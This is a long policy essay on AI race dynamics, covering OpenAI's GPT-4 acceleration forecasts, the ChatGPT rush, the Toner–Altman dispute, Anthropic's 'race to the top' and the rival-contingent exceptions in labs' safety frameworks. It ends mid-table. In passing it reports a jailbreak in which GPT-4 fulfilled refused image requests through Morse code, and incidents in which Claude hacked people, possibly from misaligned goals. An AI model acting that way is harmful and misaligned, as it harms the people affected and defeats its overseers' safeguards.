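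The choice of indicator matters too. If every launch, including GPT-4's, slipped by six months, the number of rival models released within a year of GPT-4 might hardly change, but a count of those released by a fixed date would capture the slowdown. Without knowing which indicator OpenAI used, an outsider can't tell whether the forecasters expected a delay to slow the technology itself or only rivals' efforts to imitate GPT-4.

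OpenAI could at least check the forecasts for the launch that took place against what rivals did in 2023. If those forecasts were accurate, the forecasters' estimate of what a delay would have achieved would deserve more weight. More than three years later, publishing the numbers seems unlikely to reveal any commercial secret.

### What OpenAI did with the advice

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. It sold access through a ChatGPT subscription and opened a waiting list for software developers, and Greg Brockman demonstrated the model in a public livestream. Microsoft revealed the same day that its new Bing chatbot, launched in February, was already running on GPT-4. There is little sign that OpenAI adopted a policy of delaying the launch a further six months or making it notably quiet.

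Concern about acceleration may still have influenced the timing of the release. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI gave acceleration risk as one of the reasons it spent the next six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements. (Readers who quoted the card soon after its release gave the figure as eight months.) But OpenAI needed much of that time anyway to test the model and train it to refuse harmful requests. The forecasters' advice may have led the company to wait longer if they gave it early in this period, but it probably came too late to matter if they gave it in February.

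OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size, architecture and training methods, citing both competition and safety. This may have slowed rivals by making the model harder to copy. But a company unconcerned about race dynamics would also have had a commercial reason to withhold these details, so doing so is weak evidence that the forecasts influenced OpenAI's decisions.

The forecast didn't oblige OpenAI to wait, since a delay that reduced acceleration would also have kept a useful product from customers and postponed whatever OpenAI hoped to learn from them. The company described the launch as a balance between limiting risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment. These aims are reasonable, but OpenAI didn't explain how much weight it gave the forecast or why waiting another six months would have been too long.

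Even so, this is probably the most direct study any frontier developer has published of its own effect on the race. OpenAI compared the launch with alternatives and chose indicators that could show whether the forecasts were wrong. But it did not publish its full method, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the forecasts changed any decision.

### ChatGPT as a test of quiet publicity

ChatGPT was almost certainly among the recent launches that had made OpenAI doubtful about quiet publicity. OpenAI released it on November 30, 2022, as a "research preview", with little fanfare. By January it had more than 100 million users and had helped OpenAI reach a $29 billion valuation, according to Gizmodo.

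Other companies quickly followed with their own launches. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, and Microsoft unveiled the new Bing a day later. Anthropic, which had held back Claude in 2022, released it on the same day as GPT-4. The Chinese search company Baidu presented its Ernie Bot two days after that. All of these companies had worked on language models before ChatGPT, so OpenAI had a much clearer effect on when they released their models to the public than on whether they developed them.

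Google also created a "green lane" to get AI products through internal review more quickly. This is better evidence of competitive acceleration than the launch dates because it shows a rival changing its safety process under pressure, which Askell and colleagues had warned about.

OpenAI built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, which many of its business customers were already using, and presumably for that reason it published nothing like the GPT-4 card for ChatGPT. Google's engineers could have learned a good deal about GPT-3.5 before ChatGPT launched in November. After the launch, they learned that tens of millions of people wanted to talk to such a model. A company that judges a launch only by how far the model advances the state of the art would have missed nearly all of ChatGPT's effect on the race.

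OpenAI was holding back GPT-4, partly because of acceleration risk, when it released ChatGPT. While it was taking care over GPT-4's effect on rivals, ChatGPT, which it considered a minor product, was starting a much bigger rush. OpenAI does not appear to have published any forecast of how rivals would respond to ChatGPT.

Helen Toner, a director of OpenAI at the time, later said that the company gave its board no warning of ChatGPT's launch, according to Fortune (2024), so the board had no chance to ask for a forecast of its effect on rivals. OpenAI could reply that nobody expected a research preview of an existing model to become so popular. That is probably true, and it is a good argument for making forecasts even for launches that look unimportant.

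### Toner's paper and Altman's response

In October 2023, while still on the board, Toner published an assessment of the episode in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper she co-wrote for CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where she was director of strategy. The paper is about costly signals, which are statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it fails to follow through. They are believable because an insincere company would lose something by imitating them.

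The paper describes four ways to send such a signal. A company can make a public commitment that is hard to back out of, or spend money up front that it can't recover, for example on expensive testing facilities. It can also take on continuing costs, such as regular verification, or make an investment that it may later recover, such as work on models whose reasoning is easier to inspect.

In one of the paper's three case studies, on language models, Toner and her co-authors found that researchers had welcomed the GPT-4 system card as an account of the model's risks, but that it had done less to convince people of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because ChatGPT had overshadowed it. They described how competitors tried to speed up or get around their own safety and ethics reviews, and called the result "strikingly similar" to the race to the bottom that OpenAI said it wanted to avoid. They contrasted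 this with Anthropic's delay of Claude, which they thought showed a willingness to avoid "the kind of frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur".

The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* describes the paper as accusing OpenAI of deliberately fuelling hype. That is harsher than what Toner and her co-authors wrote. They accepted that OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be relatively inconspicuous, and used it as an example of how an action can send an unintended message. The reports they cite about rivals' review processes show that ChatGPT had an effect, but the paper does not estimate how much faster rivals moved or how soon another company's chatbot would have set off the same rush.

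Futurism, citing an email seen by The New York Times, reports that Altman met Toner, an OpenAI director, and reprimanded her over the paper. He told colleagues that it put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach. He also complained that it seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's. The reported complaints are about the damage to OpenAI and do not include any argument that the paper was wrong about ChatGPT's effect on rivals.

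In an interview reported by a second Fortune (2024) article, Toner accused Altman of lying to other directors after the paper came out to push her off the board. The Decoder cites a similar account in The New Yorker, in which directors compared notes and found that Altman had wrongly described some of them as supporting her removal. Altman called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied being manipulative, and thought the discussions had been a normal boardroom debate.

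Toner and three other directors fired Altman that November. Pressure from Microsoft and the staff brought him back within days, and Toner left the board. According to Fortune (2023), Toner wrote that the directors had acted because they could not supervise the company effectively, and that they had not wanted to slow its work. She later said that after years of such problems, they had stopped believing what Altman told them.

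*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes Toner learning that only one of three enhancements to GPT-4 had received safety approval. This had nothing to do with rivals, but a board that struggles to find out whether its own company has finished its safety checks is badly placed to supervise a study of how the company affects other developers' safety checks.

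The public record doesn't show how the dispute affected later research at OpenAI. But a director had criticised OpenAI's effect on the race in October and was off the board by the end of November, which would probably have discouraged any employee thinking of publishing something similar.

### What later system cards cover

The GPT-4 card hints at the topic OpenAI would turn to next, AI speeding up AI research. In the section on economic impacts, OpenAI wrote that AI might speed up technology as a whole, "especially the development of better AI systems", and referred readers to the section on acceleration. That section covers only races, so OpenAI was using "acceleration" both for the effect of competition and for the effect of AI on its own development.

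Later system cards deal mostly with what a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, from 2024, covers attempts to find the model's flaws, evaluations of dangerous capabilities, outside tests of autonomy, and effects on society. OpenAI's card for GPT-4.5 (2025) includes tests by METR, an independent evaluator, on tasks that included AI research and development. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 30 minutes with 50% reliability. This helps show how much a model could speed up its developer's own work, but not how Google or Anthropic would respond to the release.

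The GPT-4.5 card has no section on acceleration risk, but it does include a relevant statement that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model" and brings no new frontier capabilities compared with OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. ChatGPT affected rivals without bringing new frontier capabilities, so their absence in GPT-4.5 doesn't show that its effect would be small.

It is less certain that no later card, up to those for OpenAI's 2026 models, has returned to the subject, because the passage on GPT-4 takes up less than a page and a similar one would be easy to overlook. But if OpenAI has produced the more reliable estimates it was working on in 2023, it has not drawn much attention to them.

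### The case for releasing early

OpenAI had a reason to accept some acceleration. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published less than three weeks before GPT-4, argued that a gradual transition to AGI would be safer than a sudden one. Releasing a series of steadily better models would let the public and governments get used to each one and correct mistakes while the stakes were fairly low. Everyone would have to adapt at once if a developer worked in secret for ten years and then released something close to AGI.

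There is evidence that OpenAI learned from its releases. It used data from ChatGPT, including answers that users had flagged as untrue, to make GPT-4 less likely to invent facts. On OpenAI's internal tests, the launch version of GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the company's latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false statements about the world. Outsiders also found weaknesses that OpenAI had missed. Shane Jones, a software engineer, discovered that GPT-4 sometimes fulfilled image requests in Morse code that it refused in English.

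But society also needs time between releases. GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT, when schools were still working out what to do about ChatGPT. If the aim was to help people adapt gradually, the forecasters' six-month delay might have served it well. OpenAI could answer that GPT-4 already existed, and that the longer it stayed private, the larger the jump would seem when it was released. This is a good argument for releasing a finished model, but it doesn't justify training the next one as soon as possible.

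OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* also suggested that AGI would be safer if it came soon, provided that progress from there was slow, because there would be less unused computing power for a sudden leap. Researchers call this unused computing power a compute overhang. If the computing power available for AI doubles every year and developers use all of it, each year's largest training run is twice the size of the last. If they stop for five years while chips continue to improve, the next run could be 32 times the size of the last one, and its capabilities might surprise everyone.

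Developing AI sooner, however, leaves less time to prepare for it. An Astral Codex Ten essay on OpenAI's plan pointed out that if dangerous AI arrives in 2043, alignment researchers have twenty years from 2023 to learn how to control it, and they lose a year for every year OpenAI brings that date forward. Having advanced models to study may help them learn more per year, which would offset some of the loss, but the leap in capabilities that OpenAI avoided would still need to be more dangerous than the lost time. One reader of the essay offered a different defence, that many groups were already close to the cutting edge. If so, restraint by OpenAI alone might have delayed dangerous AI very little. The forecasts were meant to answer this kind of question, and their published result, that a delay would reduce acceleration, suggests that OpenAI's choices made at least some difference.

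OpenAI's later spending weakens the argument about unused computing power, which assumes that the supply of chips grows by itself and that developers only decide whether to use it. Successful products attract investment, which pays for more chips. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* estimates that the world's supply of AI computing power has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. OpenAI isn't responsible for all of that growth, but it has contributed through its spending as well as through ChatGPT's popularity. Built In puts OpenAI's data centre commitments at $1.4 trillion over eight years.

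OpenAI could fairly reply that an overhang consists of computing power that developers aren't using, so if it puts each data centre to work as soon as it opens, there is no idle stock to cause a sudden jump. Second Thoughts describes the industry as having moved from an overhang to a shortage, which supports this. But the case for reaching AGI early was that less hardware would be available to scale it up. A company that believed this would want the supply of chips to grow slowly, and OpenAI has been paying for it to grow faster. Anyone who now finds a much more efficient way to train AI can apply it to far more hardware than existed in 2023.

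The same spending makes a later slowdown harder. If frontier developers agreed to stop large training runs for a year, they would still have most of their data centres at the end of it, plus any that had opened in the meantime. The overhang that OpenAI warned about in 2023 would be much larger than if the company had slowed down that year.

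## Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier

The former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic believed that AI could be catastrophic, but they started another company to build it. They argue that powerful AI is coming whether or not they take part. A careful company at the frontier can study the most capable models and work out how to make them safe. It can also show that careful practices are compatible with commercial success, so that rivals copy them. If these claims are all correct, Anthropic's participation makes the race safer.

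Anthropic published the first half of this argument in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), six days before it released Claude. The company expected rapid progress because the computing power used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and larger models trained on more data were predictably better. Anthropic might have preferred a transition lasting centuries, but thought it had to prepare for the one it expected.

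The same document mentions that members of the founding team had developed scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model improves with size, data and computing power, and had led the effort to train GPT-3. As Hilton observed of OpenAI, GPT-3 greatly increased the industry's focus on large language models. So Anthropic's founders had started some of the progress they expected to happen anyway. By 2023 other companies could certainly continue without them, but that doesn't settle how soon powerful AI would arrive. If it would arrive in 2035 without Anthropic and in 2033 with it, the world has two fewer years to prepare because of Anthropic, even though powerful AI was coming anyway.

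Anthropic worked with the largest models because many serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also need capable models. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge which is right, and this doesn't help if the systems argue badly. If large models turned out to be very dangerous, someone would also need to have one to prove it.

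This is a good argument for giving safety researchers access to frontier models, but a weaker one for starting a company to train them. Anthropic now lets outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Researchers with that kind of access at OpenAI or Google could do much of what Anthropic wanted to do, without adding a competitor. But no frontier developer was offering such access when Anthropic started in 2021.

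### What Anthropic said about speeding up the field

Anthropic admitted in 2023 that its plan involved "a difficult trade-off." Safety research on large models might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying obsolete systems. The company said that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up progress. It also aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, even when it didn't publish how it had achieved them.

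These are sensible precautions against the spread of methods, which is one way of speeding up rivals. They do less about the other ways, since rivals can see even without Anthropic's research papers that customers like Claude and that investors will pay for the next version.

*Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, a critical note on Andy Matuschak's website, criticizes the company for not discussing how its actions would affect other labs or why those labs would pay attention to its safety work. This is slightly too harsh, because Anthropic did suggest that if alignment research made models more valuable to people, other developers would have a reason to invest in it. But this mechanism also adds to race dynamics, because training a model to be helpful and honest makes it a better product, which puts more pressure on rivals.

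### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Anthropic had already acted on its concern about acceleration. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

A release that summer would have come months before ChatGPT. It might have started the chatbot rush early, or it might have attracted little attention, since Anthropic was small and not widely known. Anthropic may also have had other reasons to wait, such as a shortage of computing power to serve customers. Still, the company gave up a chance to be first in what became an enormous market, and it presented the decision as part of its effort to avoid speeding up the field.

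OpenAI commissioned forecasts of how GPT-4's launch would affect rivals, and it is unclear whether they changed anything. Anthropic published no forecast, method or indicator for Claude, but it did hold back a model. This approach worked only while the model stayed ahead of what the public could use. Once ChatGPT had closed most of the gap, releasing Claude no longer seemed likely to accelerate AI development much, and Anthropic joined the race.

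### Had Anthropic promised not to advance the frontier?

In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that its largest version, Opus, beat competing models on most common benchmarks. This surprised people who thought the company had promised to stay slightly behind its competitors. They and others began an argument on AI safety researchers' forums that has not entirely ended.

Anthropic's written statements were fairly modest, and it did not promise never to release the world's best model. In the 2023 document, it said that it usually kept capabilities research private and would be careful about demonstrations. It planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if safety standards could be met. It also said that it should act as though alignment might prove unsolvable until it had enough evidence otherwise, which some critics read as a reason not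 to push ahead at all.

The stronger promise comes from reported conversations in which, according to critics, Anthropic's leaders gave early investors, employees and others the impression that the company would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. But one employee who had tried to understand the strategy before joining remembered something vaguer, that Anthropic would think carefully about when to release models and would advance capabilities for the sake of safety work.

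A later account by a former employee partly supports the critics. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and resigned in the summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. But Zarkesh joined seven months after Claude 3's release, so the description of the early years is presumably second-hand.

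The evidence suggests that several people believed Anthropic's policy was stricter than the written one, and that this belief helped the company, since it gave investors and recruits who worried about a race more reason to support it. Anthropic could have corrected this belief with one public sentence before it released Claude 3. The evidence doesn't show that Anthropic broke a published commitment.

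People also disagreed about whether the release mattered. Some thought that a slightly better score on selected tests, a year after GPT-4, would hardly speed anyone up. Others replied that rivals react when they think they are losing. OpenAI's later response to Gemini 3 supports the second view, because Altman declared a code red over a loss of users that turned out smaller than he had feared.

### The race to the top

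The second half of Anthropic's argument, about what rivals will do, has become more prominent as the company has grown. Dario Amodei calls it the "race to the top". The clearest statement is his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, that responsible practices attract talented people and so push other employers to match them, and that detailed public reports on risk help society supervise the whole industry. He says "race to the top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

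He also admits that, although the strategy works better for the leading company because it can pull others upward with more force, "being ahead also accelerates the field." He writes that Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years and has made many mistakes. Chief executives seldom say publicly that their company's success speeds up a dangerous race. But Amodei doesn't say how much Anthropic's success accelerates the field, or how he would know if the acceleration had come to outweigh the good influence.

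Amodei's main evidence is about hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many have said they came because of some responsible practice. Amodei says he asks each of them to "please tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". He reports that after a few do, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

This idea is attractive because it gives rivals a selfish reason to be careful. In the 2013 Oxford model, precautions only slow a team down, so no team would want to copy a careful competitor. Amodei says precautions can also make a company faster by attracting better researchers. Suppose a safety practice slows a company down by a week but attracts recruits who save it two. Every company would then have an interest in adopting the practice, and in keeping it once the others had adopted it, because researchers would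 leave a company that dropped it.

If the same practice sets a developer back ten weeks, however, nobody will adopt it to help with hiring. The mechanism should therefore spread practices that are easy to adopt and easy for outsiders to see, such as publishing a safety policy, much better than demanding ones such as delaying a model. The demanding ones may matter more when a race gets close.

The hiring story is weak evidence that the mechanism has worked. Amodei doesn't name a practice, a rival or a date, and a company can be very interested in a practice without adopting it. Candidates also have reasons to say what Anthropic wants to hear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that people who want to fit in at Anthropic will praise a practice and give other companies a false impression of how much it matters to recruits. He doesn't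 think this does much harm, since the usual effect is to make rivals more careful. But rivals could give this praise less weight if they realised that Amodei had asked for it.

### Did rivals follow?

Safety frameworks are the best example in Anthropic's favor. The company published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

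The three frameworks may have had a common cause. *Two Anthropics*, an essay on a personal website, points out that shared pressure from regulators could also explain why rival labs have similar frameworks. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at a second summit in Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks. METR, the evaluator that later tested GPT-4.5, was also promoting such frameworks and had advised Anthropic on its policy. OpenAI had arranged tests of GPT-4 for dangerous capabilities before the RSP existed.

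The timing of the slower companies helps separate the explanations. Meta and xAI published their frameworks in February 2025, around the deadline they had accepted in Seoul and well over a year after Anthropic. If they had mainly feared losing recruits, they would probably have published sooner. OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic for many of the same researchers, published within three months of Anthropic. Anthropic probably led OpenAI to publish somewhat earlier and influenced what its framework contained, while governments did more to get the other companies to publish.

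Biological safeguards are a harder case. Anthropic introduced stricter protections against bioweapons misuse with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI applied its own high-level biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent in July. But two companies with similar models will often discover similar dangers at about the same time. OpenAI had warned in February that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, so it was already heading for the same decision.

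Customers can also push developers toward weaker safeguards. Amodei said in October 2026 that Anthropic's biological safeguards are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. This gives competitors a commercial reason to be less strict. Rivals also don't always follow Anthropic's political positions. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that OpenAI was ceasing to support export controls on AI chips while Anthropic continued to defend them.

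In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long and mostly critical analysis on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) concedes that Anthropic has "probably counterfactually improved" some of its competitors' safety practices. That seems right, but it is a much weaker claim than Amodei's view that the forces behind the race to the top are "very strong".

### Influence in Washington

Anthropic's influence on regulation makes it harder to tell what would have happened without the company. Anthropic backed SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. If rivals now keep their frameworks because the law requires them, Anthropic may still deserve some of the credit.

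Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describes influence on policy as a large part of the company's case for leading. The argument is that a company at the frontier gets a say in Washington and can use it to ask for strong rules. Nvidia, which sells chips to the whole industry, objects to the rules themselves. Its spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that lobbying for "regulatory capture against open source" was not a race to the top and would make AI less safe. Anthropic replied that it stood by its support for strong and balanced export controls. Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling more chips, but a company that helps write its own industry's rules also deserves some suspicion.

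In October 2026 Anthropic was criticized over a draft federal bill it had been circulating to lawmakers, which Politico published. Hashim judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in Congress, and thought it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the draft translated policies the company had advocated for months and did not contain everything it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him as saying that some of the company's ideas, including those on slowing down, were too new to put into legal language. But if commercial success gives Anthropic political influence, the bill it uses that influence to promote is what matters, and this one disappointed many of the people who had hoped the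 strategy would work.

### Nathan Calvin's nine objections

One of them was Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. On October 19, he wrote that Anthropic was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue, and listed nine things that made its intentions hard to read. Two days later Amodei replied at length on X. *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his post had more than 800,000 views.

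Four items on Calvin's list concerned speed: an in-house team designing chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy internal spending on accelerating AI research, and Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks. Mowshowitz, who reproduces the list, summarises Amodei as answering that these were ordinary business and came before his call to slow the frontier.

That may be a fair answer to an accusation of hypocrisy, but it doesn't address the effect on rivals. Companies usually speed one another up through ordinary business, and a rival deciding how many chips to order will care about the size of Anthropic's orders, whatever Amodei had said by then about slowing down.

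Anthropic had also revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to drop unilateral commitments to pause, and had written a second, weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility.

Amodei was more apologetic about the remaining three, agreeing that the company could have handled them better and taking responsibility. One was the draft bill. Another was a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration, rather than misaligned goals, for incidents in which Claude had hacked people. Anthropic later walked the letter back. The third was a comment that "you can't do safety from second place", made after the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which encouraged developers to take steps such as admitting outside evaluators.

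The comment about second place matters most for the argument about racing because, if it were true, a safety-minded company would have to lead almost regardless of the consequences. But in a footnote to his November essay, Amodei writes that the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. So Anthropic could slow down somewhat and keep part of its influence. Somebody would need to estimate how much influence it would lose before deciding whether leading is worth the acceleration.

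Amodei gave his own list of nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. They included support for SB 53, the biological safeguards, a clash with the US Department of War, a refusal to sell to companies controlled from China, and a recent contribution of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. He believed they "far outweigh" Calvin's list.

The clearest sacrifice was delaying the general release of Mythos, a class of models with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic had the models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, after it had built stronger safeguards. Until then, only a small group working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

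These decisions are good evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, or "costly signals" in the terms of Toner's paper. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot, though he thinks other legitimate considerations compelled the decision in several cases. But sincerity doesn't show that Anthropic influenced its rivals, and Amodei's list of what the company gave up includes little about how OpenAI or Google responded. Holding back Mythos gave defenders about four months to repair software, which is valuable in itself, but it's unclear whether the delay made any rival slower or more careful. By October, Anthropic was reporting that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. A company can also use a model in its own research while delaying its release.

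### What a net estimate would need

According to Amodei, Anthropic's founders believed that AI would be less dangerous with their company in the industry than without it. This is a counterfactual claim about the whole industry, and Anthropic does not appear to have published an estimate that supports it. Amodei also states that the track record validates the strategy, and he labels this judgement as his own view.

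Anyone estimating Anthropic's net effect would have to start with what would have happened without the company. Some of its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made it faster, more careful, or both. They would then have to estimate how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of Anthropic's models, its spending on chips, and the rivals that train on Claude's outputs. They would have to weigh that against the safety practices other companies adopted because of Anthropic, the research nobody else would have done, and the benefit of having a careful company among the leaders instead of a careless one. They would also have to decide how to value time, since an extra year helps safety researchers but delays the medical advances that first drew Amodei to AI.

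Reasonable guesses could easily differ on whether Anthropic's existence makes the world safer or more dangerous. Suppose Anthropic brings powerful AI forward by a year, and each lost year adds two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Suppose also that the practices rivals share with Anthropic reduce the risk by three points. If Anthropic caused all of that reduction, its existence lowers the risk by one point overall. If regulators would have brought about half of the reduction anyway, Anthropic accounts for only one and a half points of it, and its existence raises the risk by half a point. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good ones.

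Some parts would be easier to study than others. For example, Anthropic could record which practices its recruits mention to other employers, then check whether those employers adopt them sooner than practices that nobody mentioned. The comparison would be imperfect because recruits might favour practices that were already becoming popular, but it would still be better than an anecdote and could show that Amodei was wrong.

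### Two races at once

Mowshowitz thinks the net effect is probably negative. He says Anthropic is running two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices, and draws its rivals into both. That would be worthwhile if the practices were enough to make superintelligence safe. But he considers them "woefully inadequate". If he is right, everyone reaches superintelligence sooner, with precautions that don't make it safe.

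Amodei answers that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how hard alignment is. If ordinary care and competence will solve it, spreading them through the industry is worth some acceleration. If it needs a scientific breakthrough that might take decades, even a large improvement in rivals' practices may not make up for losing a year or two.

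CA23 criticizes the strategy on different grounds. It infers from Anthropic's actions that the company intends to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause to use its lead for alignment research, and then gamble on some decisive act to secure the future. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month, which isn't long enough for much research.

Amodei explicitly rejects the idea of winning with safe AI before others can build the unsafe kind. He also wants governments and companies to slow down together, which would make a private lead less important. But the Mythos episode partly supports CA23's concern. Anthropic had a lead of several months and, by Amodei's account, used up much of it on safeguards for a single class of models.

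Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of stopping the development of superintelligence, makes a moral argument in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He is unsure whether a company can be justified in building a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that it expects to do so more safely than its competitors. But he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. Anthropic can point to Amodei's proposed legislation, the outside evaluators and a delay to its next large training run. But it will struggle to meet Soares's standard of "everything in your power", because it circulated a weak bill in the autumn.

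Amodei's November essay goes further than that bill. He proposes a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, describes voluntary first steps towards that limit, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But the promise to stop has the same weakness as OpenAI's promise to assist a rival, since Anthropic would decide for itself whether the condition had been met.

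That decision might be hard to make honestly, which is the most troubling point in Zarkesh's letter. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with real sacrifices but finds its net impact "hard to justify", arguing that it has pushed the frontier, helped Chinese developers through distillation, and pressed OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI. Zarkesh then explains why Anthropic's employees might not see this. The company justifies leading largely by its distrust of whoever would lead instead. That justification weakens if its rivals look better, so employees have a reason to keep thinking badly of them.

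This bias would affect the first input to a net estimate, which is how dangerous the industry would be without Anthropic. Zarkesh became fully aware of the bias only after leaving and talking to people at other labs. Anthropic's employees know the most about its conduct, but someone outside the company should probably choose the first input.

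## Safety rules that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic hopes that rivals will copy its safeguards, but it and OpenAI have both written down what they may do if rivals don't. Under certain conditions, OpenAI may weaken its own safeguards, and Anthropic may go ahead without the stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry. Each company's precautions therefore depend partly on how its rivals act, and those rivals may be responding to something the company did.

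### How the exceptions grew

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the post that proposed such safety frameworks, already included an exception for careless rivals. It warned that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead. It suggested that a company could keep building more powerful models if it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and still thought the risks from other developers were unacceptably high. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that continuing was no longer safe.

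Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 had a narrower exception. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in October 2024, broadened this exception. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

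### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI put its exception in the main text of its *Preparedness Framework* (updated April 2025). The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could cause severe harm in a new way, and OpenAI must have safeguards even during development.

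The clause applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI argues that this could raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does, and limit how much its own safeguards can achieve. If it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust its safeguards in that area, but only if it meets these conditions:

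- It judges that the change does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it. The conditions are stricter than the critics' brief descriptions suggest, but OpenAI itself decides whether they are met. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice.

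OpenAI's internal group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are good enough. The framework doesn't apply the clause's conditions to this step, so a rival's release could influence a decision without OpenAI announcing that it had adjusted its rules.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had publicly promised not to build or release a model able to cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind. Under version 2.2, if a model needed stronger security than Anthropic could provide, even temporarily, Anthropic would delete the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. It would also pause training on any model at least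 as capable until the security was in place.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic kept its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons but moved more demanding measures, such as security that could stop state-backed thieves, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It promised to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks.

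The policy's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), dated July 8, keeps this argument and says that the situation has not yet arisen. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive, speaking to TIME, questioned unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

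In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) blamed competition, slow government action, and tests that could no longer show whether a model was safe or dangerous. It also cited the research organisation RAND's view that the security needed to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

The new policy has an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could take over AI research or dramatically speed it up.

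| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
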